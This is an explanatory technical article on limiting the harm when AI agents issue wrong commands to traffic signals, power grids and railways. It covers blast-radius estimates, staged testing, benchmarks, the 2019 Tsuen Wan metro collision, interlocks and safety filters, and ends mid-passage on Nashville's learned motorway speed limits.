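# Containing errors when AI agents act on shared physical infrastructure

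## What AI agents control and how one wrong command spreads

Traffic signals, railways, power grids, water networks and gas networks are shared physical infrastructure because many people depend on the same equipment at the same time. Computers have run much of this equipment for decades. Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers, controllers and sensors that do this work, as distinct from the office systems that handle billing and email. Nearly all of it is conventional automation, in which people wrote every rule that turns a measurement into a command. An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions, which it can either issue itself or submit for approval. Its behaviour comes from training, so nobody can tell in advance what it will command in every situation.

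AI agents will issue some wrong commands, as human operators and conventional programs do. To limit the harm, engineers can test the agent before giving it any control, check each command before releasing it, cap the size and speed of changes, prepare ways to undo them, and give people the means to take over or switch the agent off. Experience with these safeguards comes mostly from conventional automation and only partly applies to agents. How much each safeguard matters depends first on where the agent connects to the equipment and what it may do there without a person's consent.

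### From software to moving parts

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, sorts AI applications using the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial control system into levels. The field devices at level 0 are sensors, which measure the process, and actuators, which change it. Local controllers at level 1 read the sensors and drive the actuators, each for one site or one piece of equipment. Supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3 gather data from many local controllers and send them settings. Human operators work at screens on these levels. Levels 4 and 5 are the organisation's business networks, where much of the planning happens, days or months before any equipment moves.

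Examples include a road junction, a railway line and a power feeder, which carries electricity from a substation to a district's homes and businesses.

| Layer | Road junction | Railway line | Power feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Traffic studies, timing plans | Timetable, track-work schedule | Demand forecast, maintenance schedule |
| Supervisory system | Traffic management centre | Dispatching centre | Distribution control room |
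| Local controller | Signal controller in a roadside cabinet | Interlocking for points and signals | Protective relay at the substation |
| Field devices | Vehicle detectors, cameras, lamps | Train detectors, point motors, signal lamps | Current and voltage sensors, breakers, switches |

An engineer draws up a timing plan for the traffic lights that sets how long a full cycle takes, how that time is divided between the approaches, and how long each junction's green lags behind its neighbour's. The traffic centre sends the plan to a controller in a cabinet at the junction, which switches the lamps. Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan regardless of traffic. Actuated control lengthens or skips a green depending on whether detectors register vehicles, and adaptive control recalculates the plan from live measurements. Cities were using all three before anyone used a learned model to control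 lights on a real street.

An agent can connect at any of the upper three layers. In the cabinet, it would decide when the green light ends at one junction. In the traffic centre, it would send plans to hundreds of cabinets at once. In the planning office, it would draft a recommendation but not control any lights. Moving an agent from the cabinet to the traffic centre therefore lets it affect more junctions and also puts more devices between its commands and the street.

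Those lower devices limit the harm a wrong command can do. A railway's interlocking clears a signal only when the track ahead is free and the points are locked in place. An agent in the dispatching centre could hold the wrong train for ten minutes, but as long as the interlocking works, it could not route two trains onto the same stretch of track. On the feeder, an agent in the control room might close a switch that moves too many customers onto a neighbouring line. The relay on that line would trip its breaker when the current passed a set limit, which would protect the cable but cut power to the customers. Many of the dangerous commands from an agent high in the stack are therefore ones that every device below accepts as valid, such as a legal timing plan that doesn't suit the current traffic or a permitted switching step at a bad moment.

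### Four degrees of authority

Suppose an agent in that control room calculates that moving 300 customers from one feeder to another would relieve an overload. If the agent is only allowed to give advice, it has no connection to the switch. Its proposal appears on a screen, and an operator who agrees does the switching with the usual tools.

With action after approval, the agent prepares the command itself, and the control system sends it once the operator consents. The operator has less to do but also less occasion to think the problem through. With action under supervision, the agent sends the command on its own while an operator watches and can veto or interrupt it. Supervised action is strictly a closed loop, because the agent's output changes the physical system without a person approving each action, but in a fully closed loop nobody is assigned to watch.

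These degrees apply to kinds of command more than to whole products. The same agent may adjust a green light by a few seconds on its own but only propose that the city repaint a lane. An operator who wants to know whether "the AI" controls a network will usually need to check each thing it can change separately.

### What agents do in 2026

Two years ago, there were few documented cases of AI controlling live infrastructure. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed accounts of AI use in American energy, water and finance and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. It found no current or near-term use of any AI in water utilities' operational technology. Many of the applications in the literature existed only in laboratories or small trials, and it was often unclear whether a reported "AI" system was generative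 or traditional.

Road traffic control has since adopted agents fastest. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) that Shanghai's traffic police have deployed agents at more than 1,200 junctions, on 15 main road sections and in 5 core areas. Average speeds rose by 4.1% at the junctions, 14.3% on the road sections and 12% in the core areas. Officers who used to spend the morning peak adjusting lights by hand now do other work, which suggests that the agents control the lights live. In other cases the agents have less authority. Near one hospital, the AI traced a recurring jam to a full car park, and the traffic police then retimed 20 surrounding junctions. The agents also propose lane alterations, but only as advice. Xinhua doesn't say who monitors the live adjustments or can veto them, so they could be supervised or fully closed-loop.

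Beijing's Haidian district has a smaller system with more published detail. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that cameras track vehicles through the junctions, a large AI model analyses flows and queues, and the system generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. When a junction clogs, the system automatically extends the green by 1 to 15 seconds. It runs at 19 junctions, but the reported gains (speeds up about 21%, a congestion index down about 19%) come from 13 of them. Beijing Daily's later *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) describes the 13-junction area as the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control. This does not fit neatly with the usual division of labour, since CISA and ASD's ACSC place small predictive models in the operational layers and large language models in the business ones, although Beijing Daily does not specify what kind of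 large model Haidian uses. In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明（唠“科”）* (2026) still described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot.

The speed gains deserve some caution because they come from the authorities that run the systems, by way of state and municipal media, and neither city's figures include a comparison group. Beijing Daily also compares Haidian's lights with a weak baseline, a fixed-time plan that stays the same 24 hours a day. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that researchers often compare learned signal control with fixed-time plans, although adaptive control is the prevailing practice. It adds that many experiments train and test a model on the same narrow range of traffic, and concludes that challenges remain before such control is ready for real streets. Some operators have deployed learned control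 anyway. Outside China, a learned system has set speed limits on a motorway near Nashville through 67 roadside controllers, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Google's Green Light, probably the best-known AI product for traffic signals, recommends timing changes to city engineers but does not control the signals. It infers signal timings from the movements of phones running Google Maps. Vancouver joined in July 2026, and Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that Google has no connection to the city's signal systems and that the city decides on every change. In Boston, most recommendations are minor, such as moving a few seconds from one approach to another, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*.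 By May 2025 Green Light covered 114 junctions there, without controlling their signals, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Google itself estimates that the program could reduce stop-and-go traffic by up to 30%.

Electricity companies mostly use AI to forecast and to advise. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a support tool that gives its operators recommendations in real time. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that inconsistent or unauditable outputs have held back wider use. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid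 Burden* (2026), but funding a tool does not mean it is ready to control equipment such as breakers. In New York, the uses that officials named in September were inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The state's regulator now requires each utility to report twice a year on what AI it uses and of what type, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The need for this requirement suggests that public information about AI use is incomplete, for gas and water as much as for power.

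Research agents for the grid do more, but in simulation. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses conventional power-flow software to try to bring a simulated network back within its limits after a component is lost. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. They observe that such agents are still barely used in engineering work that requires verified calculation, which is unsurprising given that more than half the cases were not fully repaired.

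Rail is further behind, at least in the German reporting. ntv's *Deutsche Bahn will Verspätungsprognosen mit KI verbessern* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bahn plans to use AI to predict delays and tell passengers about connections. Bahnblogstelle's *Kaum mehr ein normaler Tag* (2026) describes how human dispatchers in Frankfurt's suburban rail control centre still direct traffic when points or signals fail. Driverless metros have existed since the 1980s, but they were developed using conventional automation. It is unclear whether any railway elsewhere already lets an agent dispatch trains.

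### Measuring the harm from one command

The term blast radius covers how many people and how much equipment a wrong action affects, how badly, and for how long. As a rough calculation:

blast radius = reach × severity × duration

duration = time to detect + time to stop + time to restore

Reach is the number of people or vehicles affected per unit of time, and severity is the harm to each. Duration is the time it takes someone to notice the fault, stop the commands causing it, and return the system to normal. These three parts are separate because different safeguards shorten them.

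In an invented case, an agent at a traffic centre sends out a bad signal plan that adds one minute to every vehicle's passage through a junction. Each junction carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and the fault lasts 30 minutes, so 500 vehicles at each junction lose a minute. At 20 junctions, the total delay is 10,000 minutes, or about 167 vehicle-hours. At 2,000 junctions, it is about 16,700 vehicle-hours. The error and the delay per vehicle at each junction are the same in both cases, but the total is a hundred times larger in the second because the agent had permission to write to a hundred times as many signal cabinets.

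Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 20 to detect the fault, 2 to stop it and 8 to restore the old plan everywhere. An off switch that works twice as fast would save one minute and prevent about 3% of the harm. Halving the detection time would save ten minutes and reduce the harm at 2,000 junctions to about 11,100 vehicle-hours. Confining the plan to 200 junctions until it has been shown to work would reduce the harm to about 1,670 vehicle-hours, even without faster detection.

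When a fault causes a queue, each minute does more harm than the one before, which the multiplication does not account for. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour arrive at a junction where the bad plan lets only 800 through. The queue grows by 200 vehicles an hour, and the accumulated delay after T hours is 200 × T² ÷ 2 vehicle-hours, which is 25 after half an hour and 100 after an hour. Delay continues to build after the old plan is restored. If the junction can then pass 1,200 vehicles an hour, the 100 cars waiting after a half-hour fault take another 30 minutes to clear, adding 25 vehicle-hours. So a fault that runs twice as long causes four times the delay, and half of that delay comes after the command has been corrected.

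A single total can also mislead about severity, because it combines harms as different as a minute's delay for a million drivers and the delay of one ambulance. An operator is better off estimating delay, damage and injury separately.

### Why shared infrastructure is a special case

Someone who distrusts an AI product can usually stop using it, and Vancouver can leave Google's scheme with 60 days' notice. A driver at a red light in Shanghai or a household on a feeder has no such option. Most people harmed by a wrong command never agreed to the agent's use and may not know that it exists. Because they cannot opt out, nearly all their protection has to come from the operator.

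The parts of a network also affect one another. A hundred cars waiting in a single lane, at about seven metres each, form a 700-metre queue. In many cities, that is long enough to block the next junction, even if the signals there are working properly. Xinhua reports that rush-hour queues on two Shanghai roads used to spill over at the upstream junction, and that the AI now coordinates the two sets of lights so that cars arrive in batches. The same coordination would pass a mistake at one junction on to the other. Failures spread even faster in a power grid. When one line trips, its load shifts to the remaining lines, which may then trip too. CISA and ASD's ACSC list cascading failure from more tightly coupled actions among the risks of AI in operational technology.

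An error from a traffic centre can spread without such physical contact, because two junctions on opposite sides of a city may receive the same bad plan in the same second. Coupling then spreads the damage outward from each junction. An operator who watches only for trouble moving between neighbouring junctions would at first see scattered local jams with no obvious common cause. Detection, already the longest part of the 30 minutes in the example, would therefore take even longer.

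The operator also cannot always limit the damage by shutting everything down. Engineers can take a faulty web service offline while they look for the fault, but stopping trains between stations strands the passengers, and shutting off a feeder may cut power to someone's breathing equipment.

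## Testing an agent before it is given control

An operator who can't safely shut a network down needs to find as many of an agent's faults as possible before the agent controls anything. Engineers can do this in six stages, moving from a computer model to the real network.

| Stage | Source of measurements | Where the agent's commands go | Evidence before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline simulation | Simulator | Simulated equipment | No severe errors in normal, rare and faulty conditions |
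| Hardware in the loop | Simulator | Real controllers connected to a simulated process | Correct behaviour with real delays, refused commands and switches to standby equipment |
| Live data without action | Real sensors | A log | An explanation for every large disagreement with the existing controller, over a period that includes bad days |
| Advice | Real sensors | An operator's screen | Few rejected proposals, and none that would have caused severe harm |
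| Limited control | Real sensors | A few sites, within narrow limits | Better results than at comparable sites, and successful rehearsals of human takeover and shutdown |
| Wider control | Real sensors | More sites, or wider limits | The same evidence again for each expansion |

### Offline simulation

In offline simulation, the agent reads simulated measurements and its commands change only simulated equipment. The simulator may be a digital twin, a computer model of a particular physical system that engineers keep up to date with measurements from that system. Engineers can run thousands of cases overnight, including some that nobody would stage on a live network, such as losing two power lines during a heatwave. Once the agent is in operation, they can also use a simulator to check individual commands.

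An agent that does well in simulation can still do badly on the street, because every simulator leaves something out. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for learned traffic signal control. They trained controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in a second that stood in for the real world. After matching the two environments, they introduced one kind of difference at a time: in what the sensors report, how commands take effect, how vehicles move, or the city's goals for the signals. Each made the controllers perform worse.

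Delay reduced the controllers' performance the most. They made a decision every 10 seconds, but the second environment carried it out 20 to 60 seconds later, just as a real signal may run a countdown before it changes. By then, the queue that justified the decision might have gone. Methods that predicted what traffic would be like when the delayed command took effect recovered most of the lost performance. Training a controller with the delay, but letting it act on current measurements, recovered far less.

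The other differences were harder to correct. No method for dealing with altered sensing, vehicle movement or goals helped on every network, and when detectors failed, even the best method tended to make the controller perform worse than it did with no correction. The experiment did not include pedestrians or test several differences at once, and it used a simulator to represent the real world. It is therefore better evidence about which differences matter than about how much performance a real city would lose. Before an agent leaves simulation, engineers should at least measure the delays and sensor errors on their own network and test the agent with those and with worse ones.

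### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets testers compare agents. PowerAgentBench, probably the most relevant for power grids, has two parts. One of them, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), gives an agent a simulated network with 46 lines and transformers and asks which pairs of simultaneous outages would most overload the rest. There are 1,035 pairs, but the agent may simulate only 80 before it reports the 20 worst. A program that the agent can't see calculates all 1,035 and checks whether the agent simulated the cases in its report. One of the benchmark's measures is the false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs that the agent failed to report with evidence. A false-safe answer is especially harmful because the operator then sees no reason to look further.

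GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models tested, found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple rule found 52% by ranking pairs according to how heavily loaded the lines already were. None of the language models tried to relieve the overloads, although they had a tool for it. Another model, Command-R, found some severe cases but usually failed to submit a report.

Results in the second part were much better. In one task from *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by adjusting four settings, with at most five attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and its smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine. In the other task, agents had to identify the most dangerous of ten short circuits and evaluate remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6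 nine, Haiku 4.5 seven, and a small Qwen model none. All ten runs of each task used the same case, so a perfect score is good evidence that a model can repeat its success on that case, but much weaker evidence that it would succeed on a different one.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) is broader, with 41 kinds of task ranging from fault currents to battery scheduling. Three agents each produced valid solutions to 39 or 40 of the 41 public tasks and to 40 or 41 of a fresh set. The tasks are small, with networks of a few nodes, and do not require the agent to operate professional power-system software. The most useful finding for an operator may be an error in the benchmark's scoring program, which marked all three agents wrong in one case where they had correctly identified the faulty section of line. The benchmark's self-checks had missed the bug because the reference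 solution used the same faulty function as the scoring program. An operator's acceptance test could contain a similar error, so it is worth working out some of the answers by hand, as Trashchenkov did for three kinds of task.

Agents that are good at one task may be poor at a related one. *TrafficClaw* (2026) reports that existing traffic agents built on language models controlled signals well but did much worse on other parts of the transport system. *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on tasks about a single device but struggled with analysis across several. An operator should therefore test each kind of command separately. Exam-style tests of transport knowledge are even weaker evidence, because control actions need their own tests, as *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) points out. None of these benchmarks covers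 train dispatching.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Benchmarks usually vary only the model, but the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built two testbeds that also vary other conditions. One of them, Mjölnir, launched in April 2026 and lets utilities and suppliers upload their own models and attack them in a controlled setting. The results indicate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

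Stormbreaker followed in July and extended the testing to language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more components around the model, such as its instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In limit discovery, they make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

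In Trashchenkov's tests, the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 inside one agent program and 0.44 inside another on the same tasks. These were single runs, but the gap is large enough that an operator should approve the whole configuration, not just the model, and repeat the tests when any part of it changes. Limit discovery can help set the conditions for use. For example, if a grid agent starts to fail when four sensors drop out, the operator might withdraw its control after two drop out.

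The department's announcements describe methods but give no scores for any agent. Both testbeds come from its cybersecurity office, and Stormbreaker is partly meant to show how well AI can attack or defend a network, so good results there would not on their own show that an agent is ready to operate a breaker.

### Real controllers, and the fault that simulation missed

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real controller to a simulated process. A traffic agent would send its commands to the same model of signal controller used at the roadside, while a computer simulates the traffic. The test shows the true delay, which engineers would otherwise have to estimate, and which commands the controller refuses. Under some of the American signal rules that Al Rafi and colleagues simulated, about 43% of the changes between signal phases were forbidden, and the lights did not change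 when the agent requested a forbidden change.

Hardware tests should include standby equipment, which is easy to neglect because it seldom runs. In March 2019 two trains collided on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan metro line while the operator, MTR, was rehearsing with a new signalling system. The system was conventional automation with no learned model. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by EMSD, the government department that regulates railway safety, traces the collision to a standby computer.

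Three computers were available to control the trains in each zone. The second ran in step with the first, and the third was for use if both failed. The third deliberately did not copy all the others' data, so that one piece of corrupt data could not disable all three. It was supposed to rebuild the missing data, including the list of conflict zones, which are areas where routes meet and only one train may enter at a time, but a programming error prevented this. When it took over during the rehearsal, its data contained no conflict zone for the crossover at Central station, so the system let two trains in. One struck the other at 19 km/h at 2.44 a.m., outside service hours. Both drivers left hospital the same day.

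The error had been in the software for 20 months, since the contractor changed the program in July 2017 after finding that it departed from the original design, according to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper. Neither the factory tests nor the site tests had fully simulated conflicting routes after a switch to the third computer. The design documents didn't mention that this computer lacked the conflict-zone data, so testers had no written requirement to check. MTR had held eight drills in the previous month without a problem, but these covered other situations, such as power failures and faulty points.

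After the collision, investigators ran the same software on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and the simulated trains collided too, as did those in a test that used the actual computers from the line. The simulators were good enough to reveal the fault, but nobody had used them to run the scenario that triggered it before the collision. A more realistic simulator would not have solved this problem, which is different from the one that Al Rafi and colleagues studied.

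In February 2019 an independent safety assessor had warned MTR that weaknesses in the contractor's software process made the likelihood of an unsafe incident unacceptably high, but the assessor's remit did not cover whether the system was ready for test runs with trains. Roderick Smith, one of the experts EMSD consulted, thought it might be impossible to test such complex software offline for everything that could happen, since the test scenarios depend on what people think to include. The difficulty is greater for an agent. The Hong Kong investigators could find and read the faulty code once they knew where to look, whereas a learned model has no line of code that corresponds to a bad decision.

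The line's new signalling finally entered service on 15 March 2026. Each train had run at least 200 km under it over 18 months, including simulated peak-hour service, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026). RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026) reports that on the first day some trains still stopped slightly out of place and drivers had to adjust them by hand. MTR had expected such problems and prepared about 200 staff to help.

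### From live data to control

When an agent runs on live data without acting, the existing controller keeps running the network and engineers record what the agent would have done. They may discover that a camera fails in low sun or that a meter sends its readings late. They can also compare the agent's choices with those of experienced operators.

Testers can't observe the effects of an agent's commands if those commands aren't carried out. Suppose the agent would have held a green light for ten more seconds. The next measurements still come from a junction where the light changed on time, so the agent's next decision responds to traffic that its own command would not have produced. A mistake that builds up over many decisions may never appear in this kind of test, so an agent that looks sound for months can still be unstable once it has control.

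At the advice stage, operators carry out the agent's proposals they agree with, so engineers can measure how the network responds and ask why operators rejected the rest. The results will make the agent look better than it is, because operators tend to remove its worst proposals. A dangerous proposal should count as a failure even if nobody acted on it.

Google's AI for cooling data centres advised operators before it was given direct control. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), from 2016 the system recommended settings for operators to check and apply. The operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that applying the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018 the AI was applying its settings directly, under the operators' supervision. Every five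 minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the action with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints.

Google listed eight safeguards for the new arrangement. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The remaining actions had to satisfy limits set by the operators and then a second set in the local control system. Software monitored the AI for violations and could switch smoothly to a neutral state, and conventional rules were available as a backup. Operators could leave AI control at any time. Google also initially limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

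Google reports that energy savings grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to more data. That complicates testing, because a model that keeps learning is no longer quite the one engineers approved. They also don't name any test result that the system had to achieve before it took control. They explain the switch to direct control by the operators' workload, which is a reason to want automation but not evidence that it is safe. A data centre is also an easier setting than a city, because Google owns all the equipment and can return to conventional rules without holding up traffic.

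Expanding an agent's control can create faults that didn't exist at the smaller scale. Traffic queues at one junction can spread to its neighbours, so a successful trial at scattered junctions is poor evidence for giving the agent control of a whole district. Engineers would learn more by first testing it on a small group of neighbouring junctions, even though a mistake there could do more damage than at isolated ones.

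### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every action has the same probability *p* of a severe error and that trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

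*n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For small samples the exact formula is better. Ten clean runs out of ten, like those of Opus 4.8 with the solar plant, give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. Eight clean drills would give about 31%, even if every drill had covered the right situation.

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions a year and must average at most one severe error a century. It will perform 100,000 actions in a century, so its error rate must be no more than 1 in 100,000. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 300,000 clean trials. These would take 300 years in normal operation, but a hundred computers could simulate them in about two days at a minute per trial. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000, and if engineers then change the agent to fix the fault, strictly speaking they must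 restart the count. An agent that acts every five minutes, as Google's did, takes about 105,000 actions a year and would need some 32 million clean trials to show that it meets the same target.

Trials on a live network are rarely independent. Two decisions made ten seconds apart at the same junction involve nearly the same traffic, so the 8,640 decisions made there in a day may cover only a few dozen different situations. Counting each decision as a separate trial makes the record look far stronger than it is.

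Even a large number of trials can miss a fault if they leave out the conditions that cause it. Suppose an agent takes 2% of its actions during storms and makes a severe error in one in a thousand of those, but never in other weather. At 1,000 actions a year, it would make two severe errors a century, twice the target. An engineer who tested only in fair weather would see no severe errors in 300,000 trials, or even in 3 million. With the true mix of weather, 6,000 of the 300,000 trials would involve storms, and about six would probably fail. Testing only in storms is more efficient, because 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

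Engineers can therefore save a lot of effort by testing an agent in the conditions where it is most likely to fail, provided they know what those conditions are. At Tsuen Wan, a single trial would probably have revealed the standby computer's fault, because the fault appeared whenever investigators recreated the situation.

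## Fixed limits that no command can cross

An interlock is a device or program that makes a forbidden combination of states impossible, whatever anyone commands. If an interlock rules out every state in which an agent's error could kill someone, engineers can show that the interlock works instead of running 300,000 clean trials of the agent to show that fatal errors are rare. This is usually easier because an interlock is simpler than an agent and changes less often. The established examples are all in conventional automation, where engineers built them to guard against human mistakes and faulty equipment long before anyone proposed a learned controller.

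### Railway interlockings

A train route runs from one signal to the next. When a dispatcher, a timetable program or an agent requests a route, the interlocking checks that the track is clear and that no conflicting route is in use. It then moves the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another), confirms that they have reached the right position, and locks them. It clears the signal only after the points are locked. If any check fails, the signal stays red.

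The points must stay locked even if the dispatcher or agent later changes the command. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Locking, route*, the points ahead of a train cannot move once it has passed the signal, although the interlocking may release each section of track as the train clears it. A train that is still approaching may be too close to stop if the dispatcher turns the signal back to red, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Locking, approach* requires the points to stay locked and conflicting signals to stay red until a set time has passed. An agent that reversed its decision every ten seconds therefore couldn't move the points under a train.

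These rules are few enough for a computer to check completely. *Why does it fail?* (2026) gives the example of a verification program that must prove an interlocking shows green only when the route ahead is locked and no overlapping route is locked. Such a proof covers every sequence of requests, including those no tester would think of, but it relies on an accurate description of the track, which the standby computer at Tsuen Wan did not have.

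Suppose an agent in a dispatching centre schedules two trains to enter the same single-track section from opposite ends at 10.00. The request for train A arrives first, so the interlocking locks its route and clears its signal. When the request for train B arrives, the interlocking keeps B's signal red because A's overlapping route is already locked. If A takes six minutes to cross, B leaves at least six minutes late. A schedule that put a slow freight train in front of five expresses might delay each of them by ten minutes. Both schedules are bad, but neither causes a collision as long as the interlocking works and drivers or automatic brakes obey the signals.

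Older interlockings used mechanical levers or electrical relays, while newer ones increasingly use software. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that software is easier to monitor and maintain, but that an interlocking's safety also depends on its cybersecurity once it is connected for diagnostics, updates or remote management. An agent should be able to request routes, but its login should not let it edit the interlocking's rules.

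### Conflict monitors and protective relays

The controller at a road junction also has a list of forbidden combinations, but the controller can fail. A separate device in the cabinet, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and checks it against a table of movements that may have green together. If northbound and eastbound traffic both have green for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor overrides the controller and sets all the signals to flash. Because the monitor measures the lamp wires and not the commands, it can catch a wiring fault as well as a bad instruction. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City area's regional council, every signalled junction has such a monitor.

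Engineers disagree about what the lamps should then do. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring* specifies flashing yellow on all sides, whereas *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department's signals manual, says that a malfunction should produce only flashing red. Flashing red is more cautious because American drivers must stop before entering the junction, while at flashing yellow they need only take care. It also slows traffic more, which makes a false alarm at rush hour more disruptive.

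The protective relay on a power feeder trips its breaker if the current stays above a set threshold, and many relays act faster the larger the excess. One widely used curve gives the time to trip, in seconds, as

*t* = *k* × 0.14 ÷ ((*I* ÷ *I*ₛ)^0.02 − 1)

where *I* is the current, *I*ₛ the threshold, and *k* a setting that engineers choose for each relay. Take a threshold of 400 amperes and a *k* of 0.1. If an agent switches too many customers onto the feeder and the current reaches 600 amperes, the relay trips after about 1.7 seconds. A short circuit of 4,000 amperes trips it in 0.3 seconds. The calculation is the same whichever person or program closed the switch.

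An interlocking blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect, but a conflict monitor or relay acts only after the dangerous state has begun, so it has to be fast. All three need accurate readings, and an interlocking that receives false ones may permit the state it is meant to prevent. A relay also protects only its own equipment, and can spread a blackout by tripping.

### Safety filters for agents

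Engineers can put similar limits around an agent without understanding how its model makes decisions. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex arrangement for conventional software in the 1990s. An untrusted controller normally runs the process while a simple, trusted controller stands by, and a monitor hands control to the trusted one when the process gets too close to a limit. Conventional rules provided a comparable backup for Google's data-centre AI.

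The monitor must hand over control while the trusted controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent fills a water tank at up to 5 cubic metres a minute, and the trusted controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes two minutes. Up to 10 cubic metres may enter while the valve closes. If the monitor reads the water level once a minute, another 5 may enter between readings, so it must hand over control once the tank has room for only 15 cubic metres. If it waited until there was room for only 5, the tank could overflow even though the monitor had detected the danger.

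Taking control away from the agent is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly over a limit. A safety filter can instead release the allowed command closest to the one the agent proposed. If *a* is the agent's command, *x* the current state of the process and *S*(*x*) the set of commands allowed in that state, the filter finds the command *u* that solves

minimise ‖*u* − *a*‖² over all *u* in *S*(*x*)

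The double bars stand for distance. For a command made up of two numbers, the filter minimises (*u*₁ − *a*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *a*₂)². If the agent's command is already allowed, the distance is zero and the command passes unchanged.

Suppose an agent asks two pumps for 70 and 50 litres a second, but the main they share can carry only 100. The closest allowed pair is 60 and 40, at a squared distance of 10² + 10² = 200 from the request. Cutting all 20 litres from one pump would also respect the limit, but at a squared distance of 400. If the second pump cannot run below 45, the closest allowed pair becomes 55 and 45. If neither pump can run below 55, no pair is allowed, and engineers must decide in advance what to do in that case, such as stopping one pump.

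The allowed command closest to the agent's request isn't always the best one. The agent may have requested 50 litres from the second pump because the district that pump supplies was short of water. Engineers can give changes to that pump more weight in the formula, but they have to anticipate the need.

The set of allowed commands can also shrink gradually as a limit approaches. For the tank, engineers might require that the free space shrink by no more than a tenth each minute. With 40 cubic metres free, the tank could gain at most 4 in the next minute, and with 10 free, at most 1. As long as the valve responds promptly and the readings are right, the tank never overflows and there is no abrupt handover. Control engineers call a quantity used this way, here the free space, a control barrier function.

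When an agent chooses from a short list, engineers can use action masking, which removes the forbidden options beforehand. The agent then picks the remaining option it rates highest. A filter instead replaces a forbidden choice with the nearest allowed one, regardless of the agent's ratings.

### The speed limits on Interstate 24

The learned speed-limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville combines a mask with several filters. It sets the limits displayed on 67 gantries, spaced about half a mile apart along 17 miles of road that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. The limits change to slow drivers before they reach a queue. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) first used a program with hand-written rules to set them. On 8 March 2024 a learned policy took over, choosing 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each gantry every 30 seconds.

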